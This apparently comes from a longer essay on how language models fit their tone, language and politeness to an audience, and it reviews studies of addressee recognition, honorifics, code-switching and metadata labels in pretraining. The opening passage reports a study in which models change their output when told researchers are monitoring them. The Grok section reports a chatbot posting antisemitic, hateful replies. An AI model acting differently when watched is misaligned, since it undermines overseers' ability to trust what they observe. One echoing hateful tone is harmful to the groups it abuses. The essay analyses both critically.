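A developer can also describe the audience in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) had four copies of GPT-5.2 debate whether AI is conscious, and varied how the prompt described observers. They measured lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It rose by 24.9% between the first and last rounds when the prompt described university researchers monitoring the debate, and by 17.7% when it described the researchers as an audience that was not monitoring the debate. This was the only significant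 difference between any two of the five conditions.

Lexical diversity normally falls as a text gets longer, because words like "the" recur. The study measures how diversity changed between rounds, so a change in message length between rounds could explain the result. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report only average lengths. Messages written for the audience were 3% longer on average, which is too small a difference to explain the result, but the averages don't show how length changed over the debate. Suppose vocabulary grows as length to the power of 0.7, a plausible figure for short texts. The gap between the conditions would then disappear if messages had shrunk about 18% more over the debate in the monitored condition than in the audience condition. Without the lengths for each round, the study is weak evidence of a change in register.

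### Grok and the tone of the thread

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, expressed support for Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" (Ha, 2025, *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*). xAI blamed a system update that had been active for 16 hours. It said it had run experiments to find the instructions responsible, and Willison (2025) quotes its list of them.

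One of the three instructions was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." Gold gives the same wording in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, and xAI later paraphrases it as "follow the tone and context". According to xAI, the instruction made Grok prioritize matching earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

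Matching users' tone may not have been the only cause of the abuse. The other two instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and told it to reply like a human and be engaging. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) pointed to a further line, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI's explanation gives no results from its experiments, so it is unclear how much of the abuse came from matching users' tone. The company also had an interest in tracing the hatred to its users.

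But if xAI is even partly right, Grok's replies would have scored well on a measure of convergence. Their tone suited the person Grok was answering, but not the other people who could read the thread, including members of the groups it abused. Jimmy Carter had a milder version of this problem when his *Playboy* interview reached religious voters. The tone also did not suit the speaker, since people expect a company's product to behave differently from an anonymous user. Even in a private chat, the norms of the people a remark attacks matter too. In many hateful threads, it would have been most appropriate for Grok not to reply.

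### Whether to speak at all

Most chatbots answer every message, which is reasonable when only one person is writing to them. In a group, a model first has to work out whether anyone is talking to it.

Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue*, tested GPT-4o on three-person discussions in Japanese. The speaker singled out someone to speak next in only 75 of 387 turns. GPT-4o correctly judged whether anyone had been singled out, and who, in 80.9% of turns, but always answering "nobody in particular" would have scored 80.6%. In the 75 turns where someone had been singled out, it named the right person only 9 times and answered "nobody in particular" 60 times. In one case, a speaker asked whether two parts of Nagoya weren't rather far apart. The question was meant for the participant who had been about to recommend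 Nagoya, but the speaker didn't name him. Asked who would actually speak next, GPT-4o was right 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing between the other two people.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on four-person meetings in English and asked 12 people to do the same tasks. The last column gives F1 scores out of 100.

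| | Who is being addressed | Whether the speaker will change | Who speaks next |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 75.0% | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.4% | 69.8% | 57.7 |
| Gemini without sound or video | 59.6% | 69.5% | 64.8 |
| Gemini without the earlier conversation | 38.3% | 67.1% | 25.7 |

Gemini relied heavily on the earlier conversation and gained little from sound and video. But the video did contain useful information. Qwen3-14B, a text-only model, improved its score for predicting the next speaker from 51 to 68 on the full set of meetings when its input included what each speaker was looking at, which a transcript normally leaves out.

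Even without it, Qwen3-14B predicted the next speaker better than the people did. But the people were not native speakers of English, had to answer by intuition, and had no transcript of the earlier conversation. They would probably do better in a meeting of their own.

Predicting who will speak is also different from deciding who should. If one manager constantly interrupts, a good predictor will pick him as the next speaker, but an assistant shouldn't interrupt as he does.

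An assistant that recognises the addressee still has to decide whether to speak. In the full set of meetings that Fukuda and colleagues used, speakers addressed 48% of utterances to the whole group, so an assistant that replied whenever it was among the people addressed would answer about half of all utterances.

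## Choosing a language or a level of politeness

English often lets a speaker stay vague about their relationship to the listener. "It's raining" suits a child or a bank manager. Korean speakers have to choose a verb ending that fits the listener. In Javanese, even basic words change. "Me" is *aku* in casual Javanese (Ngoko) and *kula* in formal Javanese (Krama), which people use with parents, bosses and some strangers. *LoraxBench* (2025), a set of tests in 20 Indonesian languages, covers both forms. Bilingual people face a similar choice between languages each time they speak.

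A model's choice of language or level of politeness makes its assumptions about its audience easy to see. English speakers can disagree about whether a reply was too chatty, but a reply to someone's boss in Ngoko, the informal level of Javanese, is clearly in the wrong register. Grammar also preserves some of the social context in a corpus. In Korean dialogue, nearly every sentence contains a sign of the speakers' relationship, even after a pipeline has removed their names.

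A model may choose badly because it can't reliably produce the right form, because it infers the wrong relationship, or because it falls back on whatever was most common in its training data. Naming the form in the prompt helps to separate these explanations. If the model still gets the form wrong, a wrong inference about the relationship can't be the reason. If naming the form solves the problem, the model must already have been able to produce it.

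### "It's raining" in Korean

Korean traditionally has six levels of politeness towards the listener, called speech levels. Three are common in modern conversation.

| Speech level | "It's raining" | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| *Hapsyo* | *Biga omnida* | First meetings, formal reports, safety alerts |
| *Haeyo* | *Biga wayo* | Everyday polite conversation |
| *Hae* | *Biga wa* | Close friends and family |

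In *LoCar*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models as assistants in Korean cars. Each prompt told the model to use a randomly chosen level of politeness. The table shows how often five of the models kept to that level, and the average for all 11.

| Model | *Hapsyo* | *Haeyo* | *Hae* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 81% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49% | 83% | 96% |
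| EXAONE 4.0.1 32B | 77% | 34% | 82% |
| Kanana 1.5 | 29% | 7% | 77% |
| Average of all 11 | 66% | 55% | 87% |

One sentence at the wrong level of politeness made the whole answer wrong. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each sentence right would get only 59% of five-sentence answers right. The averages therefore exaggerate how often a driver would hear a wrong ending.

The models did best at the casual level, so a general habit of politeness can't explain these results. Jeong and colleagues found that the models often confused the two polite levels, which suggests that they control the forms imprecisely. But Korean speakers often mix those two levels in a single conversation, so a model that does the same may be reproducing ordinary usage when the task called for something stricter.

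EXAONE and Kanana come from Korean companies and were presumably trained on more Korean text than most competing models. They are also fairly small, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether more Korean text helps.

Models also had trouble recognising speech levels. When language models judged the answers unaided, they agreed with human annotators about the level 69% of the time on average. Adding a simple mechanical check of the sentence endings raised agreement to 94%.

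None of this shows whether a model can work out which level of politeness a driver would expect. Testing that would take a prompt that describes the driver, or shows how the driver talks, without specifying the level.

### Stating the relationship in Japanese

*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes J-PragEval, a Japanese test in which the model is given the relationship between the people in a scenario and must choose the form that fits. In one scenario, a junior employee is speaking to a client's senior manager, and the model must pick the right verb form from five options that mean the same thing. Other questions involve *ageru* and *kureru*, which both mean "give". The choice between them depends on whose point of view the speaker takes, and therefore on who counts as part of the speaker's group.

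A model could answer wrongly here because it doesn't know the norm or because it doesn't know the forms, but not because it failed to guess the relationship. The first version has only 56 questions for each feature, and its developers wrote them without independent checks by native speakers. With so few questions, a model that would get 70% right in the long run could easily score anywhere from 58% to 82%.

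*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) varies what GPT-4.5 is told about the relationship between writer and reader when it translates emails from English into Japanese. One prompt is only a request for a translation. Another includes the fact that an American subordinate is writing to a Japanese supervisor, and a request for language that follows Japanese norms. A third adds an explanation of the role of hierarchy and honorifics, the forms that express respect, in Japanese business.

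If a translation became suitably polite only once the prompt mentioned the supervisor, the model would have learned the norm but failed to recognize the relationship without being told. The second prompt can't test this on its own because it both mentions the supervisor and asks for Japanese norms. A better comparison would add only the words "to my supervisor".

### Who receives respect in Hindi and Bengali

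Hindi and Bengali speakers also have to choose a level of respect for the person they are talking about. "She is a doctor" is *ve chikitsak hain* in respectful Hindi and *vaha chikitsak hai* otherwise. In *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) examined 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language about people, gods, animals and fictional characters. These are the shares of articles that used honorifics, with the figures for groups calculated from the paper's ratios.

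| Subject of the article | Bengali | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 87% | 78% |
| Male | 88% | 82% |
| Female | 85% | 68% |
| Over 60 | 94% | 87% |

In both languages, famous subjects were more likely to receive honorifics, while children, foreigners and people with bad reputations were less likely to receive them. R. E. Dyer, the British officer associated with the Jallianwala Bagh massacre, received none.

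GPT-4o labelled the articles, and its labels matched human ones on 93% of a Hindi sample and 85% of a Bengali one. The small gap between men and women in Bengali could therefore be labelling error, but the 14-point gap in Hindi is harder to explain that way. Malala Yousafzai and the actress Rubina Ali, who receive honorifics in Bengali but not in Hindi, are less convincing examples. Both became famous as children, so their age may matter as much as their sex.

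Mukherjee and colleagues then had six models write short paragraphs from descriptions of such subjects. In some tests the models wrote in English first and translated their own text. English grammar doesn't mark this kind of respect, so the translator has to add it. When GPT-4o translated paragraphs about named subjects into Hindi, only 56% of the translations used honorifics.

That is well below the share in Hindi Wikipedia. The paper also concludes that models tend to use more honorifics than Wikipedia in Bengali and fewer in Hindi, but it swaps the two languages' Wikipedia figures in the comparison, so this broader pattern is unreliable.

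GPT-4o distinguished less between subjects by fame, age and sex when the prompt described them without naming them. It could clearly produce the forms, and it had the relevant facts. It may have learned how people write about particular celebrities better than it learned the general norm.

A model can use honorifics differently from Wikipedia and still reflect its training data, since newspapers and social media may use them differently too. A perfect match with Wikipedia wouldn't be ideal, because a model that copied Hindi Wikipedia would use less respectful forms for women than for men. In a small survey, native speakers disagreed about which form to use for the same person.

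### Understanding and writing mixed language

Code-switching requires a model to understand messages that mix languages, write mixed sentences that bilinguals find natural, and switch when a speaker would have a reason to.

*Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested models' understanding with difficult factual questions that mixed English with one of 12 other languages. Across 11 models, scores were about 11% lower than on the same questions in English. The score of GPT-4.1, the best model, fell from 40.1 to 36.8. The models could therefore still answer most of what they could answer in English.

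GPT-5.2 wrote the mixed questions, and native speakers rated how natural a sample of them sounded. The average was 3.9 out of 5 for questions that put English words into the other language's grammar and 3.0 for those that kept English grammar. For French, the ratings were 3.2 and 1.1. Questions in Toba Batak, a language of Sumatra, rated poorly with either grammar. Annotators also gave them low marks for accuracy, so the problem there looks more like missing knowledge of the language.

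The trivia questions had no speaker or listener, so ratings of how natural they sound can't show whether the model would switch languages at appropriate times. A bilingual person can find a question that mixes two languages natural and still wonder why anyone would ask it that way.

### Switching for a reason

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with fiction in *CSWBench*. They began with Chinese–English material from recorded conversations and a synthetic corpus. GPT-5.6 Sol turned each suitable example into an outline of the participants, topic and situation, and added details such as a plausible relationship between the characters. After checks by another model and by people, 807 story prompts remained, only 146 of them from real conversations.

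The prompts left the model to decide where its characters would switch. Jiang and colleagues then asked three questions about each switch from Chinese to English:

- Could this character make this choice, given the languages they know?
- Does it fit the moment and the people present?
- What does it contribute?

For example, a character with shaky English might repeat a colleague's English phrase to challenge it. Names, established loanwords and English that a character only quotes didn't count. These are the average scores out of 5 for the longer stories, which were about 4,000 characters long.

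| Model | Could the character do it? | Does it fit? | What does it contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.88 | 4.10 | 4.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.77 | 4.07 | 4.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.78 | 4.01 | 3.95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.81 | 3.97 | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.63 | 3.87 | 3.79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.89 | 3.87 | 3.67 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 4.89 | 3.83 | 3.61 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 4.87 | 3.81 | 3.58 |
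| Qwen3.5 397B | 4.64 | 3.66 | 3.48 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 4.65 | 3.49 | 3.24 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 4.44 | 3.28 | 3.04 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 4.41 | 3.16 | 2.91 |

The scores can't be compared across columns, because the first column comes from yes-or-no checks and the others are ratings from 1 to 5. The 4.88 in the first column means that about 98% of the checks passed. The gap between the columns therefore doesn't show that models know what their characters can say but not when they should say it. In shorter stories, about 700 characters long, every model scored between 2.9 and 3.4 on both fit and contribution, so the differences between models were small.

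A further experiment gives a better idea of whether the switches had a purpose. The researchers replaced 72 of them with Chinese and had AI judges compare the versions. When the original switch had scored well for its contribution, the judges preferred it 57% of the time. In the rest of these cases, they saw no difference or preferred the Chinese. So even many of the better switches seem to have added little.

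GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models tested, but it also helped write the prompts, identified the switches and was one of the two judges. In the shorter stories, the GPT judge favoured GPT models by about half a point out of 20, relative to human raters. Leaving out its scores for those models didn't change the ranking. The judges' overall scores correlated well with people's, at 0.86 for shorter stories and 0.80 for longer ones. But those scores include the general quality of the story, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared taste in fiction.

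Fiction is also easier than conversation in one respect, because a novelist can think of a switch first and then invent a reason for it, whereas a chatbot has to respond to a person and an occasion it didn't choose.

### Which language to answer in

People who mix languages seldom tell a chatbot which one to reply in. In *OLA*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) found that users specified the reply language in only 45 of 335 real conversations in which they mixed Korean and English. They then built a test from two kinds of request.

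In the simpler kind of mixed-language prompt, the grammar is in one language and a few nouns are in another, as when an English question about exercise contains the Korean for "warm-up set". Annotators expected an answer in the language of the grammar. In the other kind, the instruction and the text it refers to are in different languages. Someone who asks in Korean for a summary of an English article probably wants the summary in Korean, but someone who asks in Korean for corrections to an English essay wants the essay to stay in English.

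Five models chose the expected language for 61% to 86% of the simpler requests and 58% to 68% of the others. When the prompt named the language, they almost always used it, so they were able to write in both.

On the simpler requests, most errors were Korean answers to English sentences containing Korean nouns. Models often made this mistake, but when a Korean sentence contained English nouns, they answered in Korean over 99% of the time. The table shows how often they answered the English sentences in English, both without the rule in the prompt and after Oh and colleagues added it.

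| Model | No guidance | Rule stated | Rule and four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24% | 41% | 17% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 57% | 34% | 38% |
| EXAONE 4 | 52% | 46% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75% | 26% | 3% |

Gemini could evidently apply the rule once it was explained. The other models improved much less or got worse, so explaining a norm to a model doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

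A model might answer in Korean because it guesses from the Korean words that the user is Korean and would prefer that language. But the models also tended to use the language of the last word in the prompt. This looks more like a shallow habit than a guess about the audience, since the last word is very weak evidence about the user.

The test sentences may have encouraged the error. GPT-4o inserted the Korean nouns, and the Korean for "warm-up set" is the English phrase in Korean spelling. An English speaker would be unlikely to switch languages to say it, so a reader might reasonably suspect that the writer is more comfortable in Korean. Still, at least two of three annotators agreed on the expected language for every request in the test, and they rated most replies in the wrong language as uncomfortable or worse.

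The default seems to come partly from post-training and not only from the pretraining corpus. In the Qwen and OLMo families, versions tuned on people's preferences answered in Korean more often than their base models did, including when the user expected English.

Further training can also reduce the error. Oh and colleagues trained OLMo on 1,079 pairs of replies, one in the expected language and one not. Its success rose by eight or nine percentage points on English sentences with Korean nouns, and by about 16 on English sentences with Chinese nouns, which it hadn't practised. But its success fell from 48% to 44% on one of the two kinds of request that combined an instruction with a text. The training carried over to another language without teaching the model a complete rule for choosing which language to use.

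### A chatbot for people with four languages

In their study of students in Curaçao and Aruba, Bush and colleagues avoided this problem by telling the chatbots to reply in the language of the latest message. The rule suited these users, who changed language between messages but mixed languages within only 13 of their 479 messages.

It didn't always work. When one student wrote in Papiamentu, the creole of Curaçao, the chatbot replied with a question in Spanish. The student answered, in English, "Speak Papiamentu!" To choose the right language, the chatbot had to recognise Papiamentu, which has far less written text than Spanish and shares many words with it, so the error may well reflect missing knowledge of the language.

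A chatbot that must follow the user's choice of language also can't switch languages to keep its distance, as Myers-Scotton's shopkeeper did when he answered his sister in Swahili. This limit matters little for most chatbots.

The students' own choices are harder to interpret than they appear from the overall figures. When the topic changed, the share of messages in Spanish or the creole rose from 3% to 22% among students who talked to GPT-5.5, but only from 24% to 25% among those who talked to Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers hadn't assigned students to the models at random, so something other than the models may explain the difference.

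Two-thirds of the students said they preferred English with AI, although 83% mainly used the creole with friends. Those who were more familiar with AI switched less. They may have learned that chatbots work better in English, and the chatbot always opened in English, which probably encouraged them to use it too. If developers train later models on conversations like these, the models could learn to predict English from people who mainly use another language with their friends.

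## Labelling texts with their source or author during pretraining

Metadata conditioning restores some information about a text's setting by putting a label before each document during pretraining. If the Caribbean students' conversations were labelled as written to a chatbot, for example, a model could learn that the students use English with chatbots without concluding that they use it with everyone. Web text seldom comes with a note about its audience, but nearly every page has a web address that can be used as a label.

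The idea goes back at least to 2019, when Nitish Keskar and colleagues trained a language model called CTRL on documents that began with "control codes", such as the name of the source. A user could then pick a code to get a particular kind of text. Researchers later tried other labels, including dates, languages and scores for how much people would like the text.

### A web address before each document

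Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested a simple version called MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". It works like this:

1. For the first 90% of training, every document starts with the name of its website, such as English Wikipedia's.
2. The model processes the name, but the training penalty covers only its predictions of the document itself. In early experiments, making it predict the names as well slightly lowered its scores.
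3. For the last 10%, the documents have no labels, so that the model also learns to work without them.

The unlabelled stage matters a great deal. A model trained only on labelled text averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests given without labels, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model and 56.7% for MeCo.

These models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the labels saved a third of the data. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, so a gain of one point could partly be luck. But MeCo also did better at three other model sizes and on two other corpora, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

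The tests mostly cover school subjects and common sense. On SIQA, the only test about social situations, MeCo beat the ordinary model in three of the six comparisons and lost the other three. It was also no better at predicting unlabelled text. So there is little evidence that it learned more about how people behave from the labels.

A user can also put an address before a prompt. MeCo answered 54.7% of a set of common-sense questions correctly without an address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Gao and colleagues also invented a suitable site for each of the ten tests, such as a "social skills assessment" site for SIQA, and adding these addresses raised MeCo's average from 56.7% to 57.2%. The same addresses hardly affected the ordinary model. MeCo had presumably learned to use the words inside an address, since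 the invented sites were not in its training data.

Labels also affected how offensive the models were. Gao and colleagues had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt and 4,096 after Wikipedia's web address, then scored them with an automatic classifier. The address lowered the toxicity of both models' texts, and MeCo's fell further, to a small fraction of the ordinary model's level without an address. But encyclopedia articles rarely contain insults because they are rarely written to a particular person. A model that imitates them will avoid both abuse and the teasing that a close friend would enjoy. The result shows that a label can keep a model's writing in a safe register, which is easier than predicting who would mind a remark.

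### What a scrambled address can teach

Gao and colleagues also replaced each site's name with a random string of characters, using the same string for every page from that site. The model again averaged 56.7%, so the labels seem to help by showing which texts belong together, even when they don't describe the setting. Short topic descriptions that another model wrote for each document did about as well (56.6%). Using only the ending of the address, such as "org", helped less (56.2%).

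Grouping texts by source can still teach a model something about audiences. Suppose that in the hospital corpus, where "expired" turns up in 500 of 1,000 reports of a death, the reports to colleagues came from one site and the letters to families from another, each with a meaningless label. A model could learn that the first group always uses "expired" and the second never does, without being told what either site was. If a later prompt resembled the letters to families, the model could use that pattern to avoid the word.

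The method works much less well when one site has several audiences. Every message in Ana's thread on the nursing forum would have the same label, including her question, the joke about the patient who "checked out early", and the rebuke. The label would show that nurses were talking online, but it would not distinguish what a nurse may say to other nurses from what she may say to a widow.

A site label also doesn't separate the writer's influence on style from the reader's. A law firm's pages may be formal because lawyers wrote them or because clients read them. A model given only the site label can imitate the pages equally well whichever is true, but it has to distinguish the two to choose the right tone when a lawyer asks it for a birthday message.

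### Which labels help

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared several kinds of label by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Only full web addresses sped up training. The model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match a model trained without labels on 100 billion. Labels giving a quality score or one of 576 combinations of topic and format made no clear difference.

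They could not reproduce MeCo's gains, finding it no better than ordinary training. They suggest that differences in data, models or test software might explain this. Their corpus was also narrower because a filter had limited it to educational pages. The pages may therefore have varied less, making site names less useful as labels.

Their group then revised its conclusion about the other labels. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that more detailed quality scores and topics both helped, as measured by average scores on nine tests.

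| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score of 3, 4 or 5 | 46.6 |
| Quality score with two digits | 47.3 |
| One of 576 combinations of topic and format | 46.7 |
| Free description of topic and format | 47.3 |
| Five new tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 |

In the last row, five identical tokens containing no information about a document still produced 40% of the gain from web addresses. Some of the benefit of the labels in the other rows may therefore come from the extra tokens themselves. The model may have stored its own estimate of a text's quality in these tokens, since its attention to them differed between good and bad documents. All these differences are small, and the score for training without labels seems to come from a single run, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

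The end of a web address often summarises the page, so a model can also predict some of the page's words by copying them from the address. This lowers the training loss without teaching the model anything about the occasion for which the page was written.

Labels that do not speed up training can still change how a model writes. In their first study, Fan and colleagues gave a model the opening "Paris is known for" with different web addresses. After a medical site's address, the model credited Paris with major medical discoveries, including some made elsewhere, such as insulin. After the *New York Times* address it listed plain facts, and after the Reddit address it wrote chattily and announced a community of actors called "REDdit!". The model associated sites with ways of writing, although the subject changed along with the style.

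To get these texts, the researchers amplified the label's effect. They calculated each possible next token's score with and without the label, and combined them as

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label).

Setting γ to 1 gives the label its ordinary effect. A larger γ exaggerates that effect, which makes a register easier to recognise but less realistic. With a label for a fashion blog and γ at 2, the model explained that Julius Caesar's killers objected to his taste in makeup. With γ at 4, it said he had worn too much jewellery. Amplification would exaggerate manners too. If people write "Hey" in 74% of all messages but in 10% of those to officials, a model with an accurate "official" label and γ at 2 would write it in about 0.4%.

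At least one developer, StepFun, has used labels in a much larger model, with 196 billion parameters. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the model trained on documents that began with labels for their type of content, language, subject area and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, it was trained to predict both the labels and the text. After that, the labels remained but it was trained to predict only the text, because StepFun assumed that it had learned to use the labels by then. StepFun cites the earlier research as its reason for adding labels, so its decision shows that they are practical at this scale but is not independent evidence that they help. A label such as "book, English" also gives almost no information about the audience.

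### Why a model given the context may not learn to infer it

People who write to a chatbot do not label their messages, so the model has to infer the situation from the text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether labels in training interfere with this inference. It uses artificial languages because nobody knows the full hidden context of real text.

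A sentence in these languages grows from a single symbol in five steps. At each step, rules replace every symbol with two or three new ones, so the finished sentence has between 32 and 243 tokens. Each step has two possible sets of rules, and a sentence uses one set at each step. These five choices are the hidden context, and they give 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars.

Higuchi and colleagues trained small models with none, one, three or all five choices as labels. Only half the sentences carried labels, so every model also trained on unlabelled sentences. Each model then completed new sentences from their opening tokens, without labels. The table gives the share of completed sentences that were grammatical.

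| Choices given in training | 1 token | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 20% | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 0% | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

When given five tokens, the model trained with full labels never succeeded. When given 25 or more, it did about as well as the model trained without labels, and the models trained with one or three labels did slightly better.

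The researchers also fitted simple classifiers to the models' internal activity to see whether it revealed the grammar. After a short opening, the classifiers did little better than chance on models trained with three or five labels, but much better on the model trained without labels. This difference had largely disappeared after 50 to 100 tokens.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting prediction into two parts. The model must infer the hidden context from the text so far, then continue the text to suit that context. A label supplies the context, so labelled text trains the model only in the second part.

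The earlier example of greetings shows why. Suppose 90% of messages from officials contain a case number, compared with 10% of messages from friends. Without labels, a model that learns to use the case number lowers its average penalty per greeting from 0.83 to 0.64 bits. With a label for the reader, its penalty is 0.47 bits whether or not it uses the case number, so training doesn't push it to learn the cue it will need once the labels are gone.

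The zeros in the table probably exaggerate the damage, though. On unlabelled sentences, all four models predicted the next token almost equally well, with penalties that differed by less than 0.001 at every position listed. A model that gave nearly all its probability to ungrammatical continuations would have predicted real sentences noticeably worse. Perhaps the models always chose the most likely token, in which case a tiny difference between two close options could make every completion ungrammatical. The simple classifiers may also have missed information that the models stored in a less accessible form. The experiment is good evidence that labels can change how a model handles a short prompt, but it doesn't prove that the model has lost the ability to infer the context.

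The results with real text are milder. In Fan and colleagues' first study, training with web addresses raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8 when the prompt contained five worked examples, but by only 0.2 points when it contained none. Longer prompts evidently helped the model benefit from the labels, but even with short prompts it did no worse than a model trained without them. If the same holds for audiences, labels would help most with long letters and least with messages like "hey dads troponin came back high".

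One possible remedy is to put the label after the document and have the model predict it, which trains the model to infer the context from the text. In their second study, Fan and colleagues found that free-form descriptions of topic and format still helped when placed after the document, reducing the training tokens needed by about 20%. Two-digit quality scores did not help, although the model learned to predict them accurately. The researchers suspect that the model focused on the scores and learned other skills less well. For audience design, the natural exercise would be to have a model read an email and then predict who it was for.

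### Keeping one writer's texts together

A site's name gives a model little information about individual writers. But if a corpus kept one person's messages together, a model could compare what she wrote on different occasions. This would help it work out whether wording depends on the reader or on the writer's habits, when either could have produced the same corpus.

Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022), in *Human Language Modeling*, proposed training models this way. They argue that ordinary pretraining treats texts by the same person as though they were unrelated. Their alternative is to predict each word from the words before it and from the writer's earlier texts:

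P(w_{t,i} | w_{t,1:i−1}, U_{1:t−1}),

where w_{t,i} is the *i*th word of the writer's *t*th text and U represents the writer as their earlier texts reveal them. The model needs no name, age or other description.

HaRT is a language model built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It processes a person's posts in order, in blocks of 1,024 tokens. After each block it updates a summary of the writer, which influences how it processes the next block. HaRT was trained on Facebook and Twitter posts by about 100,000 people, and it matched or beat the best earlier results at detecting stance and sentiment and at estimating age and personality.

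An older approach is to label texts with a group the writer belongs to. Soni and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Dirk Hovy improved three kinds of text classification by giving words different numerical representations for writers of different ages and genders. Group labels are simple and help when little is known about a person. But they describe what is typical of a group, and they stay the same whether the person is joking with a sister or writing to a court.

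A speaker's history is more useful than a demographic label for recognising an occasion. A model given both of Foxy Boston's transcripts could recognise that she was guarded with the stranger, while one given only the label "African American teenager" would have to compare her with an average. But histories require far more data about each person and make people easier to profile.

Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, repeated the experiment with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters. They continued its pretraining on 889 million tokens by about 118,000 people, including blog posts, tweets, product reviews and books, with each person's texts grouped together, in date order where dates were available. As a control, they trained another copy on the same texts, treated as separate documents. Simple classifiers then used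 the models' internal representations to predict the star rating of a review, the stance or sentiment of a tweet, or the writer's occupation or age. The scores are F1 out of 100, except for age, which is scored by correlation.

| Task | Original model, text alone | Original model, with history | Trained on separate texts, text alone | Trained on histories, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 58.0 | 55.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 |
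| Business reviews | 66.0 | 63.4 | 65.6 | 66.8 |
| Book reviews | 59.9 | 57.8 | 61.2 | 61.9 |
| Electronics reviews | 59.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 | 60.9 |
| Stance | 64.3 | 63.0 | 69.3 | 67.1 |
| Sentiment | 62.0 | 61.4 | 63.2 | 62.9 |
| Occupation | 47.5 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 54.7 |
| Age | 0.826 | 0.853 | 0.835 | 0.858 |

Giving the original model a writer's history helped it only with occupation and age, and made it worse on the six tasks about a single text. After training on histories, the model could use them without this decline, but much of its improvement over the original came from the extra data. Compared with the copy trained on separate texts, it gained about a point or less on reviews and did worse on stance and sentiment, where most of the writers had little or no history. Its clear gains were in occupation and age, which are facts about the writer.

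Histories helped more when the researchers adjusted the model itself for each task. They raised the original model's score from 70.9 to 74.4 on business reviews and from 65.3 to 68.8 on electronics, without any special pretraining. Putting the history into an ordinary prompt improved results on three tasks and worsened them on three.

A reviewer's history can also mislead a model. One reviewer who had written a series of angry complaints gave a Chinese restaurant four stars and praised how fresh the food tasted. The model that used his history predicted one star, while the model that had only the review correctly predicted four. An assistant that judged a user's mood from old messages could make the same mistake.

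The study is a limited test of the idea, because Soni and colleagues could adjust only about 0.17% of the model's parameters. The choice of texts is a larger problem for audience design. Someone's product reviews all address roughly the same strangers, and their public posts mostly reach the same followers. Keeping these texts together shows how a person's writing varies from day to day, but not how their language changes between audiences such as their mother and their bank.

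### A test with two readers

None of these experiments tests whether a model tells one person something that it withholds from another. Gao and colleagues measured test scores and toxicity, Higuchi and colleagues measured grammar, and both studies of writers' histories mainly measured how well models classify text. The continuations of "Paris is known for" come closest, but the researchers named a website as the source, and the reader was whoever visits it.

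A direct test could use work emails, which record their recipients. Researchers would train one model on emails labelled with the recipient's relationship to the writer, and another on the same emails without the label. Each model would then report a patient's death, once to a colleague and once to the patient's daughter. Researchers would measure how much more often each model writes "expired" to the colleague than to the daughter. A model that never used the word would score zero, because it would not be adapting its wording to the reader. Running the test both with the relationship stated and with only the recipient's last message would show whether training with labels had taught the model to infer who the reader is or only to respond to a stated label.

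Even perfect labels would not restore the remarks that people decided not to make, such as the ones about a colleague's weight.

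## What later training teaches about context

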